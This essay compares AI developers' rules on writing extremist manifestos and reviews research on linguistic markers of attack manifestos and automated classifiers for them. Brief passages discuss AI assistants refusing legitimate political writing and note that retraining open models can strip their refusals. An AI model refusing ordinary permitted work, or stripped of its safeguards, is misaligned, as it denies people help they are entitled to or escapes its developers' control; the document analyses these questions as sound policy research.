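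Under this approach, the model should help with a request for "a manifesto for people who have given up on petitions." If the user adds that he will leave it at the scene, the model should stop giving him the benefit of the doubt. The model must not ask about his purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This instruction is contested because his answer might settle some doubtful cases.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the same principle with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify starting the company. Someone writing a peaceful but very radical party programme could expect the same treatment.

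### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority essentially the same and the "red-line principles" unchanged. Those principles include a commitment that nobody may use the models to facilitate terrorism or other acts of violence, so the broadest prohibition relevant to an attack manifesto keeps its exact wording.

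Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mention no change to the rules on extremism, hatred or transformation requests. Both are short news reports that could easily omit a change of wording, so anyone writing a policy or a test should check the October 2025 phrases against the new text.

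Several of the reported changes affect political writing. A new subsection tells the model to use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants, so two users who ask for the same manifesto could get different replies. OpenAI also discusses users who might, on reflection, regret a request, such as one for an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret but must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. For the Ostley leaflet, the model could warn that the line about heroes might cause legal trouble and then let the campaigner choose, provided no firm rule forbids the line.

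### Anthropic's many senders

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Extremist propaganda isn't on the list. For most harmful requests, Claude has to weigh benefits such as creative expression and political freedom against the likelihood and severity of harm, how many people it would affect and how much difference Claude's help would make.

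The constitution describes an exercise that is especially useful for manifestos, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the reply that would be best across all of them. Many people send Claude similar messages, so its choice of reply works more like a policy than a single decision. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can grant others even if most senders mean badly, because the possible harm is slight.

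A small calculation shows how this works, though the constitution itself contains no formula. Let *p* be the share of senders who are planning violence, *b* the benefit of helping an ordinary sender, and *h* the extra harm from helping a dangerous one. If the only choices are to help everyone or nobody, helping is better when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

If 1,000 people ask for an angry manifesto against a company that has polluted their river, and one of them is planning an attack, helping is the better policy unless the extra harm from helping him is at least 999 times the benefit to each of the others. The harm is plausibly below that level if the text contains no violence, since he could write his own complaints about the river. If 1,000 people instead ask for a statement to publish after they have shot the company's directors, some will be novelists, but a much larger share will be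 planning an attack. The extra harm from helping an attacker would also be much greater, because the finished text could inspire others even if the person who asked for it never acts.

Claude has more options than helping fully or refusing. It could write the river manifesto for everyone but leave out any call to hurt people, which would serve nearly all of the 999 and give the attacker little. The exercise can also affect the tone of a refusal. If most senders are harmless, Claude can decline without implying that this one is dangerous.

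The weakness is that nobody knows *p*. A model that estimates it from tone will assume the worst about people who are merely furious. The policy also changes who sends the message, because if Claude readily writes killers' manifestos for novelists, some people will falsely claim to be novelists. Even so, the exercise makes Claude consider the harm a refusal would do to everyone else who might have sent the message, which a list of prohibitions does not.

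Claude's users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy, which is stricter about content. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. It also prohibits promoting violence or intimidation against individuals, groups, animals or property. The inclusion of property is important for the Ostley leaflet, because praise for burning down a depot looks much more like promoting violence when violence includes damage to buildings.

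### Google, xAI and Meta

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates violent extremism, hate speech or the incitement of violence. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Of the five developers' policies, this one gives novelists the clearest basis for an exception, though Google decides whether to grant it.

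In 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, had a much shorter policy that focused on obeying the law and avoiding serious harm to people. In instructions published late that year, xAI told Grok to refuse users who were clearly trying to commit crimes and to avoid overly realistic help with crime in role-play. It otherwise placed few restrictions on offensive content. xAI's rules could therefore allow a manifesto full of contempt for a minority but with no call to violence, which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could prohibit.

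Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, prohibited promoting violence or terrorism and harassing people or groups. It had no general ban on hate speech. The policy is a condition of the licence, but because anyone can download and retrain the models, Meta has no practical way to enforce it on a private computer.

The table compares the five developers' rules, using the versions described above.

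| Developer | Must violence be present? | Does hatred alone count? | Is fiction allowed? | May the model edit a user's extremist text? | Can a business customer change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, under the extremism rule | Yes, against protected groups | The extremism rule doesn't mention it | Yes, within limits | No |
| Anthropic | No; hateful behaviour is also banned | Yes | Claude weighs creative value against harm | No special rule; Claude weighs the harm | Not the usage policy, though context can affect Claude's judgement |
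| Google | No; hate speech is also banned | Yes | Google may make an exception | No special rule | No, though some filters are adjustable |
| xAI | Serious harm or crime is the main test | No separate rule | Yes, without overly realistic help with crime | No special rule | Not the core rules |
| Meta (Llama) | Usually; harassment is also banned | Only as harassment or unlawful discrimination | No stated exception | No special rule | Not under the licence, but retraining can remove the model's refusals |

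OpenAI's extremism rule doesn't mention fiction, although its neighbouring rule on erotica and gore allows artistic contexts. Fiction may still qualify, because the contexts listed under the extremism rule are only examples. But the permitted discussions are supposed to be critical, discouraging or factual, and a convincing manifesto by a killer in a novel will praise violence.

### Persuasion and campaigning

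None of these rules prevents an assistant from taking a side when a user asks it to. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current Spec keeps objectivity as the default but lets users explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Asking for a protest flyer counts as such a request. The model should not slant an ordinary answer because it has guessed the user's politics. Anthropic's constitution says that persuasive writing a user has requested doesn't count as lying, so Claude can argue a case it would not make on its own behalf.

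OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version of its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which states that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model is causing significant harm. That version allowed general persuasive political content but banned content designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups. Under this rule, the model could write a speech supporting a rent freeze, but not messages exploiting the fears of elderly widows in one district.

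The policies for customers can be stricter. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, it bars a candidate from getting help with even a mild election leaflet, although the Model Spec doesn't require the model to refuse. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but narrowed it in September 2025 to deceptive or disruptive uses and to targeting voters. The narrower rule fits the actual danger better. Google prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, and the Llama policy bans disinformation but has no clause specifically on campaigning.

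### Cases the rules leave open

The policies differ most clearly on sabotage. Anthropic's usage policy covers violence against property, while OpenAI's extremism rule doesn't say what violence includes. A request for an article praising activists for disabling empty bulldozers might therefore breach Anthropic's policy but not OpenAI's extremism rule, though OpenAI's ban on promoting crime could still apply.

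These rules are harder to apply to armed resistance. Suppose a user living under a military dictatorship asks for a declaration of an armed uprising that will attack only soldiers. The declaration would promote violence and fit the definition of violent extremism given earlier. A recruitment poster for the Ukrainian army also promotes violence, but few people would call it extremist. OpenAI's rule relies on the word "extremist" to separate such cases but doesn't define it. Read literally, Anthropic's usage policy would prohibit both texts. A model that refused both would deny help to people with a widely accepted right to defend themselves, but one that accepted every claim of tyranny would help attackers, who often make the same claim.

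Getting help to praise a past revolution ought to be easier. John Brown, the American abolitionist, led the killing of five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas in 1856, and people still write admiring speeches about him. OpenAI permits factual or critical discussion in historical analysis, but an admiring speech is neither. A developer could improve on this by using the British test of whether the audience would take the praise as advice for today. The model would then help with a speech about Brown's courage but decline to add a closing line telling the audience to kill their own opponents as he did.

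### Easy examples and the case for judgement

Published examples could help a model with such cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's October 2026 Spec have "overdetermined" answers. He means that several considerations support the same answer, so readers and models don't learn what to do when considerations conflict. The ISIS pamphlet example in the 2025 version has the same weakness, because almost any rule would forbid a pamphlet that explicitly tries to recruit young people to a notorious terrorist organisation.

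OpenAI says its examples usually lie near an important boundary, and that it keeps them few and uses broader tests to cover more situations. The pamphlet example shows that a disclaimer doesn't make forbidden content acceptable and that a refusal can still be useful, but it doesn't help a model decide about the Ostley leaflet. A better pair of examples would keep the blockade and the anger the same, and vary only whether the author asks readers to imitate the arson.

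More examples would still not cover everything people ask for. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic relies on judgement even more, although it accepts that firm rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of. It worries that training a model on a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't serve the person may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the constitution explains the reasons behind its guidance, which Anthropic expects to instil good values more reliably than instructions alone.

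OpenAI argues that models need detailed rules because even a very capable one can't work out from "be helpful and safe" how to trade one value against another. Reasonable people disagree about that. Rules also help because a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to the text. Publishing the rules makes developers more accountable, because the public can debate which content a model should refuse and outsiders can identify mistakes. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, found significant gaps between published rules and models' behaviour.

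For manifestos, it is probably best to firmly prohibit models from urging or celebrating present-day attacks on people, and to have them use judgement on fiction, sabotage and armed resistance. Developers would then have to publish examples of those harder decisions. Otherwise, a campaigner whose leaflet Claude or ChatGPT declines to edit can't tell whether the model applied a policy or made a mistake.

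## Reading the draft: what recurs in attack manifestos

A rule against promoting violence is only useful if a reader can tell which parts of a draft promote it. Several research groups have analysed attackers' manifestos by hand and recorded what recurs. Most read only attackers' texts, so they can show that a feature is common among attackers but not that it is rare among everyone else. Two groups also read manifestos by non-violent authors, and they disagreed about dehumanisation, which looks like one of the most useful features for telling the two kinds of text apart.

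### Fusion plus threat

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person experiences a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. Psychologists distinguish it from ordinary group identification, in which people see themselves less as individuals when they are thinking about the group. In a fused person, personal and group identity strengthen each other, and other members come to feel like family. Fusion tends to grow out of life-defining experiences, such as persecution or combat, while identification needs only shared beliefs and customs.

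The difference should matter when defending the group is dangerous. Someone who merely identifies with the group can still put their own safety first, but a fused person will defend it as they would a brother. Researchers have found that fusion predicts willingness to fight and die for a threatened group among insurgents in the Middle East, farmers in Cameroon, and football hooligans in Britain and Brazil.

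In the fusion-plus-threat model, developed by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, fusion makes violence more likely only when the person also perceives a threat from another group. Violence becomes more likely still if the person's own group condones it. Extreme ideology without fusion and threat is a much weaker predictor of violence in this model. If the model is right, an assistant that judges drafts by how radical they are is using the wrong criterion.

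Psychologists normally measure fusion with pictures and questionnaires, which members of violent groups have little reason to answer honestly. Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2022), in *Is There a Language of Terrorists?*, therefore looked for it in writing. They treated kinship words for the author's own group, such as "brothers", "our blood" or "motherland", as a sign of fusion, and a plain "we" or "us" as a sign of identification only. To identify threat, they looked for claims that the group faced annihilation, that outsiders were conspiring against it, or that war was inevitable. They counted slurs, demonisation (calling a group evil or treacherous) and dehumanisation as hostility to outsiders.

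Four features represented norms that condone violence: justifying it, glorifying martyrs, admiring earlier attackers, and dismissing peaceful methods as hopeless. The researchers coded calls to violence separately, because many online threats are empty or sarcastic and some extremists avoid explicit threats to get past moderators. That made thirteen features in all.

### Fifteen manifestos

Ebner and colleagues applied this scheme to fifteen texts, more than 4,000 pages in total. Nine were by people who carried out violence or later helped to plan it. Seven of these were attackers, from Breivik in 2011 to the man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019, and the other two were Hitler and the Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb. Three texts were by writers the researchers considered extreme but non-violent: the *Communist Manifesto*, a book on Islamic law by the cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi,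 and a work by the Norwegian far-right blogger Fjordman. The three moderate texts were King's "I Have a Dream", Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and a speech by Greta Thunberg.

Ebner recorded whether a feature appeared in a text, not how often. The table shows how many texts contained each of the main features.

| Feature | Violent authors (9 texts) | Extreme, non-violent (3) | Moderate (3) |
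|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship language for the author's own group | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to the group's existence | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Conspiracy by outsiders | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Inevitable war | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dehumanisation | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Justification of violence | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Glorification of martyrs | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Call to violence | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the nine violent authors combined kinship language with a threat, and none of the other six did. Ordinary identification combined with a threat appeared in all three kinds of text. The model predicts both results. Demonisation was much less useful, because all nine violent authors and all three extreme non-violent ones used it.

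The zero counts for kinship language are somewhat suspect. King calls white people "our brothers", but the researchers didn't count this because he was embracing humanity rather than uniting a group against outsiders, which seems fair. But al-Qaradawi writes of a "brotherhood of Islâm" as well as a brotherhood of all people, and his book still counts as having no fusion language. Trade unionists have called one another brother and sister for well over a century, and members of many churches do the same. Including one strike declaration among the comparison texts would probably have raised the count above zero.

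To check their categories, the researchers picked 100 sentences at random from the 265 they had collected as evidence for the codes, removed the writers' names, and asked two experts and then 24 non-experts to label them. Agreement with the original labels was above 90 per cent for most features, which shows that people can recognise dehumanisation or a call to violence in a sentence chosen because it contained one. To be a useful marker, a feature also has to be missing from the peaceful texts. The labelling test didn't check that, and nobody independently searched those texts for anything Ebner had overlooked.

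Six peaceful texts are also very few. If 30 per cent of peaceful manifestos contained some marker, a random sample of six would still have no examples of it about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These six were far from random, since they include some of the most celebrated political writing of the past two centuries, while the people who ask an assistant for help are mostly writing angry flyers about parking, rents or a war. Ebner and colleagues conclude that their combination of features "robustly predicts a deadly mindset", which is too strong a claim to base on fifteen texts whose authors' histories the coder already knew. They themselves call for independent replications before anyone builds an intervention on the categories.

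### What attackers share with far-right parties

A harder comparison is between attackers and non-violent authors who believe much the same things. *The Role of Violent Conspiratorial Narratives in Violent and Non‑Violent Extreme Right* (Allchorn, Dafnos and Gentile, 2022) compares six far-right attackers' manifestos with three from political organisations: the German party Der Dritte Weg, the American Traditionalist Worker Party, and a joint declaration by two Australian nationalist groups. It classes these three as non-violent because none openly called for violence.

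All nine texts claimed that white people are dying out and being replaced by others, and all nine, according to Allchorn and colleagues, used dehumanising terms for outsiders. If so, dehumanising language is better for identifying a family of ideologies than for identifying which of its followers are about to kill. The clean split in the fifteen-text study may also be largely due to its choice of comparison authors, who included Beauvoir and Thunberg and were unlikely to call an ethnic group vermin.

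Part of the disagreement, however, is probably over what counts as dehumanising. Allchorn and colleagues quote language from attackers that is dehumanising by any definition, such as a description of Jewish people as "squalid and parasitic". The passages they quote from the three organisations denounce "traitorous politicians", "foreign domination" and "degeneracy", but none compares people to animals or disease. Under the stricter definition used here, which requires such a comparison, the organisations' texts might be closer to demonisation.

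The attackers' texts also differed from those of the three organisations, which used no explicit or direct language of violence, conveyed no immediate urgency and told no story of awakening. In such a story, the author recounts the events that opened his eyes and then made him act. The man who killed nine Black worshippers in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 traced his awakening to reading about a shooting in the news, and the Christchurch attacker described three such moments. A party programme has no single narrator, so an awakening story may show only that one person wrote the text. Many harmless activists also explain how they came to their cause.

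Urgency isn't a reliable sign either. Allchorn and colleagues found none in the Halle attacker's text, which was mostly about weapons, and no imminent urgency in the text by the man who attacked a supermarket in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. Der Dritte Weg's programme scored as more violent than some of the killers' manifestos on a word count. The remaining difference is that the attackers wrote that particular people should be hurt, which the organisations did not write, whatever they may have hoped for.

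### How authors make violence seem necessary

The largest of these hand-coded studies includes no peaceful texts. Kupper and Meloy, in *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos* (2021), read or listened to 30 manifestos from attacks and one foiled plot between 1974 and 2021. They looked for the 18 items of a checklist that professionals use to assess whether someone might become a lone attacker. Meloy developed the checklist and earns income from it. The sample is more varied than the other studies' samples and includes white supremacists, jihadists, school shooters, opponents of government and men who hated women.

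In 26 of the 30 manifestos, the author presented violence as a last resort. The checklist defines this as a belief that he must act violently and immediately, often with signs of desperation. Personal grievance or moral outrage appeared in only 16, fewer than most people would expect, which suggests that a reader who waits for an obvious personal complaint will miss many attackers. In 28, the author identified with earlier attackers, with warriors or with a cause he meant to advance. The same number contained strident, absolute language or the contempt and disgust that can accompany it.

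The weight of a marker depends on how much more often it occurs in attack manifestos than in other texts. If absolute language occurs in 93 per cent of attack manifestos (28 out of 30) and, to invent a figure, 60 per cent of peaceful protest leaflets, finding it multiplies the odds that a text is an attack manifesto by only about 1.5. A marker that occurs in 60 per cent of attack manifestos and 1 per cent of leaflets would multiply the odds by 60. Kupper and Meloy report how often markers occur in attack manifestos, but not how often they occur in other texts. They also counted every manifesto as leakage, a disclosure of intent to do harm, because they treated the manifesto itself as the disclosure.

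The checklist also covers research, planning and preparation. All six spoken manifestos mentioned these, but only 11 of the 24 written ones did. Only one of the 30 contained a threat addressed directly to the target or the police. A reader who relies on operational details or direct threats will miss many of the written texts, including some whose authors argue at length that people must die.

Manifesto writers make that argument in several ways. Etaywe (2024), in *Discursive pragmatics of justification in terrorist threat texts*, analysed threats by Osama bin Laden, the Boko Haram leader Abubakar Shekau and the Christchurch attacker. Charles Darwin University's summary of the research, *Victim-blaming, manipulation, and denial*, lists the methods he found: discrediting opponents, shifting blame onto the victims, and presenting an attack as justified retaliation for an earlier wrong. The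 Christchurch attacker also repeatedly used the verb "want" to express his desire to do harm.

Most of these methods are familiar from ordinary politics. Opposition parties spend much of their effort discrediting governments, and Charles Darwin University itself notes that people whom few would call violent extremists use similar tactics. Retaliation is more specific, because the author has to say what the earlier wrong entitles him to do. A campaigner who writes "you closed our clinic, so we will vote you out" is retaliating too. The important part is the response the author proposes, which here is a vote.

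Research on markers that might hold across ideologies reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers used software to compare online magazines published by Islamic State with those of the National Socialist Movement, an American neo-Nazi group that mostly practises intimidation and harassment. Both groups described themselves as good and strong, and their enemies as wicked, violent and engaged in plots. But they used different verbs for what they do to their enemies. Islamic State's most frequent ones included "kill", "fight" and "massacre", while the neo-Nazis' were "reject", "condemn" and "stop".

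The comparison covers only two groups, one of which was fighting a war at the time. The software ignored tenses, so it couldn't distinguish a report of last month's battle from a call for the next one. A human reader can do that easily. Despite the method's weakness, it still makes sense to check what an author wants done to his enemies before looking at how he describes them.

### Types of attacker, and attackers the samples miss

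Siggery, Hunt and Tzani (2022), in *Language profile of lone actor terrorist manifestos*, looked for types among 19 attackers' manifestos, using a statistical technique that places features close together if they tend to occur in the same texts. They found three clusters, which they named Instigator, Planner and Conspiracy, and 17 of the 19 manifestos (89 per cent) fitted one of them. Because attack manifestos don't all look alike, a reader who has learned to recognise one type may miss another. The typology can't be used to judge whether a new draft is dangerous, because all 19 texts came from attackers. A harmless pamphlet about a conspiracy, for example, might fit the third type quite well.

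These studies' samples overlap heavily. The manifestos from Charleston, Christchurch, El Paso, Halle and the synagogue attack in Poway, California, appear in the fifteen-text study, the comparison with far-right parties and Kupper and Meloy's 30, so the studies' shared findings are partly about the same few men. Kupper and Meloy also left out manifestos they judged incoherent because of severe mental illness, so their figures don't cover some of the texts an assistant could encounter.

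Karmvir Padda analysed 100 manifestos by lone attackers from 1966 to 2025, according to the abstract in the Terrorism & Political Violence Next Generation Network's *Beyond the Lone Wolf*. Gender-based hatred was a primary or secondary motive in 40 per cent of them, and it often occurred together with racist and conspiratorial language. If developers take their examples from the famous white supremacist cases, their assistant may detect threats against mosques but miss threats against women.

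The grievances in attack manifestos also change. Madsen (2026), in *Ecofascist and Nihilistic Extremism*, recalls that the Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo attackers' writing about the environment drew attention, and that academics argued over whether they meant it. Their sincerity hardly matters to someone reading a draft, since millions of peaceful people share the concern. HSToday's *Study Examines Manifestos Linked to Emerging Form of Violent Extremism* covers Mackenzie Hart's research on long manifestos from a more recent, nihilistic form of extremism.

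The fusion-plus-threat model fits nihilistic manifestos poorly. An author who despises everyone may have no group to call his brothers and may not claim to be defending anything. Several of the school shooters in Kupper and Meloy's sample wrote this way, declaring their contempt for humanity in general. Ebner and colleagues accept that other motives, including psychosis and a wish to die, may be enough to produce violence without fusion. An assistant that treated kinship language as a necessary sign of an attack manifesto would miss these authors.

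### Ranking the markers

The evidence supports a rough ranking of these markers, though no study has tested one on the kind of drafts people bring to an assistant.

Tone and grievance are the weakest signs. Attackers often use angry, absolute language, but so do people who have just received an eviction notice, and nearly half of the manifestos Kupper and Meloy studied contained no personal grievance or moral outrage. Kinship language, conspiracy claims and claims that a group's existence is threatened are also weak signs on their own. A speech about climate change or a language with forty remaining speakers will describe something that may cease to exist. These features count for more when they occur together and the author blames a group of people for all of it, though the two Australian nationalist groups' declaration did this without calling for violence.

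Dehumanisation is a stronger sign. It appeared in six of Ebner's nine violent texts and, on her coding, in none of the peaceful ones. It can also make violence easier to accept, which is some reason to worry about it whatever the author intends. But three of the nine violent authors did not use it. The target also matters, as it does in OpenAI's rules on insults. A landlord whose tenants call him a parasite can address their complaint by repairing the boiler, while an ethnic group described that way can do nothing to address it.

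Admiration for earlier attackers should rank slightly higher. Only four of Ebner's nine violent authors named such role models, so its absence is weak evidence that a draft is harmless. But such admiration is hard to explain innocently in a text that recommends a course of action, because peaceful campaigns rarely take inspiration from mass murderers.

The strongest marker is a claim that violence against people is necessary, combined with a chosen target. Either one alone is a much weaker sign. Marx and Engels thought force was necessary but named nobody to attack, and Ebner coded their manifesto as justifying violence without calling for it. A boycott leaflet may name a company director and print his photograph without suggesting that anyone should hurt him. When an author argues that a particular person or group must be hurt because nothing else will work, there are few innocent explanations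 other than fiction, quotation and war.

This marker comes first because it describes what the developer wants the assistant not to write. A finished attack manifesto is harmful whatever its author goes on to do, so the marker doesn't have to predict who will attack somebody. The finding that these texts justify violence would be close to circular as evidence for such a prediction, since the researchers picked many of them because their writers had used them to justify attacks.

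The ranking is much less useful for judging the author. In *Pledging to Harm*, Hurt (2020) points out that legal systems assume violent intent can be detected in threatening language, yet few researchers have tested this. He hypothesizes that intent shows only indirectly, because someone who means to act uses a threat for a different purpose than someone who only wants to frighten people. Evidence of an author's intent usually has to come from outside the draft.

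### Trying it on an angry declaration

Here is an invented declaration from a fishing town:

> We are the families of Tarn Quay, and the port company is killing our town. Six years ago its directors met the ministry in secret and decided we should disappear. They are leeches. They lied to our fathers and now they lie to our sons. We have petitioned, voted and begged, and all of it failed. Brothers and sisters, this is war. From 1 May no boat will land a fish at the company's dock. They will fine us and they may jail us. We will still be here when they have gone.

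A strict coder could find eight of Ebner's thirteen features in the declaration. Its writers identify with a group, call its members family, describe a threat to its existence and allege a conspiracy. They demonise their opponents, compare them to leeches, announce a war and say that peaceful methods have failed. The declaration also has the combination of kinship and threat that separated the violent authors from the peaceful ones.

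The draft is not very difficult to judge using the ranking, which gives anger and grievance almost no weight. The word "leeches" justifies a second look, but it is an insult to company directors and officials for something they are supposed to have done. The writers think it is necessary to land their fish somewhere else, and they expect to be the ones who suffer for it. Their list of failed petitions leads up to a boycott, whereas in an attack manifesto it would lead up to the killing.

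"This is war" is the only sentence in the declaration that could reasonably worry anyone, and the next sentence explains that "war" means a boycott. If a user asked an assistant to shorten the declaration and the new version ended on "This is war," that explanation would be lost. A good editor would keep the boycott in for that reason, and also because readers should be told what they are being asked to do.

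Suppose the first six sentences stay the same, but the rest of the text dismisses the boycott as useless, singles out one director and argues that the town can survive only if he dies. Most of the wording and the tone would be unchanged. Someone who judged the original by its anger would have refused it, while someone who concluded from the original that such anger is harmless might accept the altered version. A courteous page with no insults, no conspiracy and no mention of brothers could also argue for killing the director, and it would be just as unacceptable.

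### Trying it on an abolitionist

David Walker's *Appeal*, published in Boston in 1829, is a much harder test. Walker, a free Black man, addressed it to Black people in the United States and beyond, whom he calls his brethren. He describes white people, as a group, as unjust and bloodthirsty, and tells enslaved readers that killing a man who is trying to kill them is no more wrong than drinking water when thirsty. Several Southern states passed laws to keep such writing out.

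The ranking puts Walker's pamphlet near the top because he argues that violence may be necessary and says against whom, although he gives no name, place or date. By this measure the pamphlet is closer to an attack manifesto than the Tarn Quay declaration is, which is accurate as a description of the text. Most people today would nevertheless defend the pamphlet, so a reader can use the ranking to identify an argument for violence, but not to judge whether the argument is a good one.

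Walker's text itself differs from the attackers' in two ways. First, the men Walker wanted his readers to resist were holding them in slavery and could kill them with little fear of punishment, whereas the Christchurch attacker's victims were at prayer and had done nothing to him. Second, Walker offers his opponents a way to end the conflict, which an author who wants people dead because of their ancestry cannot do. He tells white Americans that if they treat Black people as human beings, everyone can live together in peace, and he quotes their own Declaration of Independence to them.

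The first difference depends on facts outside the text, and every attacker believes those facts support him. A model can correctly treat slavery as real and the supposed plot to replace white people as false, but it may have no information about who burned whose village last month in a province that few journalists visit. The second difference is easier to check, because the draft shows whether the author leaves his opponents something they could do to avoid violence. Leaving them that option doesn't prove good faith, because terrorists also issue demands, as Kaczynski did.

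An assistant can treat the *Appeal* much like the speech about John Brown, and help unless the user wants Walker's argument rewritten with a group of people alive today in place of the slaveholders.

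## Scoring drafts automatically: word counts, classifiers and rare events

A careful reader can tell the Tarn Quay declaration from a call to kill the port company's director, but no company could employ enough such readers to check every draft that passes through a popular assistant, so programs have to do the first sorting. The simplest programs count words from fixed lists, while others learn from examples or apply a written policy. Researchers have reported accuracies of up to 99 per cent for such programs, but even that is not good enough to find the users who are planning an attack, mainly because there are so few of them.

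### How a word count becomes a score

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program psychologists use to study language. It contains lists of words sorted into categories. The anger list, for example, has 230 entries, including "hate", "kill" and "annoyed". The program looks up every word of a text and scores each category as the percentage of words that belong to it.

The invented Ostley leaflet, which announces a blockade and praises an old arson attack, has 52 words. Five of them ("our", "ours", "us" and "we" twice) are first-person plural pronouns, so the leaflet scores 9.6 per cent in that category.

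Unlike LIWC, the word lists in *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020) were designed for judging threats. The researchers asked 21 threat-assessment professionals what they look for in a text that might signal violence, and sorted the answers into 79 categories. They kept the 22 that a word list could represent, including weaponry, desperation, soldier and honour. Thirteen doctoral students suggested words for each category, software added related ones, and 2,318 people recruited online rated how well each word fitted. The version the researchers tested contains the 3,643 words with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10.

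One category they left out was mentions of a target, because targets vary too much from case to case for a general list. The omission is understandable, but a chosen target is half of the strongest marker of an attack manifesto.

The leaflet scores 1.9 per cent for honour because "hero" is on the honour list. The lines most likely to get the campaigner into legal trouble are "They were heroes. Where are ours?", but the honour score counts only the word "heroes" in them. The score would be almost the same if the leaflet said "They were not heroes".

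Gillbard (2021), in *Finding Hay in a Haystack*, found worse mistakes when he ran LIWC on the manifestos of ten attackers he classed as far-right. In two of the manifestos, LIWC assigned 125 words to its category for seeing, but 95 of them were "black" or "white", which the attackers had used to describe people's race. LIWC's standard lists also lacked the word "synagogue", although two of the ten men had attacked one.

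Gillbard compared the ten attack manifestos with 15 election manifestos from British parties and with LIWC's published averages for six kinds of everyday language, such as blogs and novels. The attack manifestos differed significantly from the everyday averages in 20 of 79 categories, and the party manifestos in 64. By this measure, the party manifestos were less like everyday language than the attack manifestos were. Part of the gap arises because there were more party manifestos, and a larger sample makes small differences easier to detect. With 79 comparisons, about four would also look significant by chance.

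The attackers used more words for anger and death, and more "they" and "them", than either comparison group. But Gillbard compared group averages and didn't classify individual texts, so his results give no error rate. He concluded that LIWC is unsuitable for analysing such manifestos.

### From averages to alarms

Van der Vegt and colleagues tested whether word counts could sort individual texts. They cut 22 lone attackers' manifestos into 4,572 excerpts of 100 words and compared them with 680,792 posts from blogs and ordinary forums. The manifesto excerpts scored higher in 21 of the dictionary's 22 categories, with the largest differences for soldier and weaponry words.

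The difference in grievance words almost disappeared when the attackers' writing was compared with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Stormfront's members also used more words for desperation, loneliness and suicide than the attackers did. In another test, van der Vegt and colleagues compared abusive messages that people wrote to politicians with essays in which the same people wrote down whatever came to mind. The essays scored higher for hate, grievance and frustration, so a high "hate" score can't be taken as a measure of hatred.

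The researchers then trained a classifier on the scores from both dictionaries. It identified 98 per cent of the attackers' excerpts and was 99 per cent accurate overall when tested against blog and forum posts. But only 43 per cent of the texts it flagged were by attackers. The collection contained about 149 ordinary posts for every manifesto excerpt, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of the posts produced more false alarms than correct ones. Against Stormfront posts, accuracy was 96 per cent, and only 20 per cent of the flagged texts were by attackers.

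Even these results may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the thousands of excerpts came from just 22 manifestos and it could partly have learned to recognise particular writers. When the researchers trained it on manifestos and blogs and then tested whether it could separate Stormfront posts from ordinary forum posts, its accuracy fell to between 51 and 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Using the Grievance Dictionary alone, it flagged every Stormfront post but also 90 per cent of the ordinary ones. The test was harsh, since a post on an extremist forum isn't an attack manifesto. But a developer who trained a classifier on famous manifestos and applied it to tenants' leaflets would also be using it on a kind of writing it hadn't been trained on.

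*Lexical Patterns in (Non-)Violent Extremist Content Online* (2026) used the Grievance Dictionary to compare English transcripts of violent jihadist videos with those of non-violent Salafist ones. Salafists follow a strict form of Sunni Islam, and jihadists use much of the same religious vocabulary, so religious words alone should not be enough to tell the two apart. Words in the soldier, weaponry and impostor categories were more typical of the jihadist groups. Deadline words were especially typical of al-Qaeda, while words for suicide, surveillance and violence were typical of Islamic State.

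Some of these markers don't carry over to the far right. Impostor, suicide and surveillance words were more common on Stormfront than in attackers' manifestos, and weaponry words were only slightly less common. Soldier words separated the violent texts fairly well in both comparisons, which makes sense because people who intend to kill often describe themselves as fighting a war. However, the Salvation Army and the families of Tarn Quay also describe themselves that way. The jihadist study also compares groups of texts, and a reliable difference between groups does not show how many individual speeches a program would misjudge. The study recommends that people read the texts in context to reduce false positives.

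### The Violence Risk Index

Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2023), in *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, combined twelve markers from their study of fifteen manifestos into a single score, the Violence Risk Index. A statistical test on the manifestos had shown which markers best separated violent authors from non-violent ones. The researchers used the results to put the markers into three groups:

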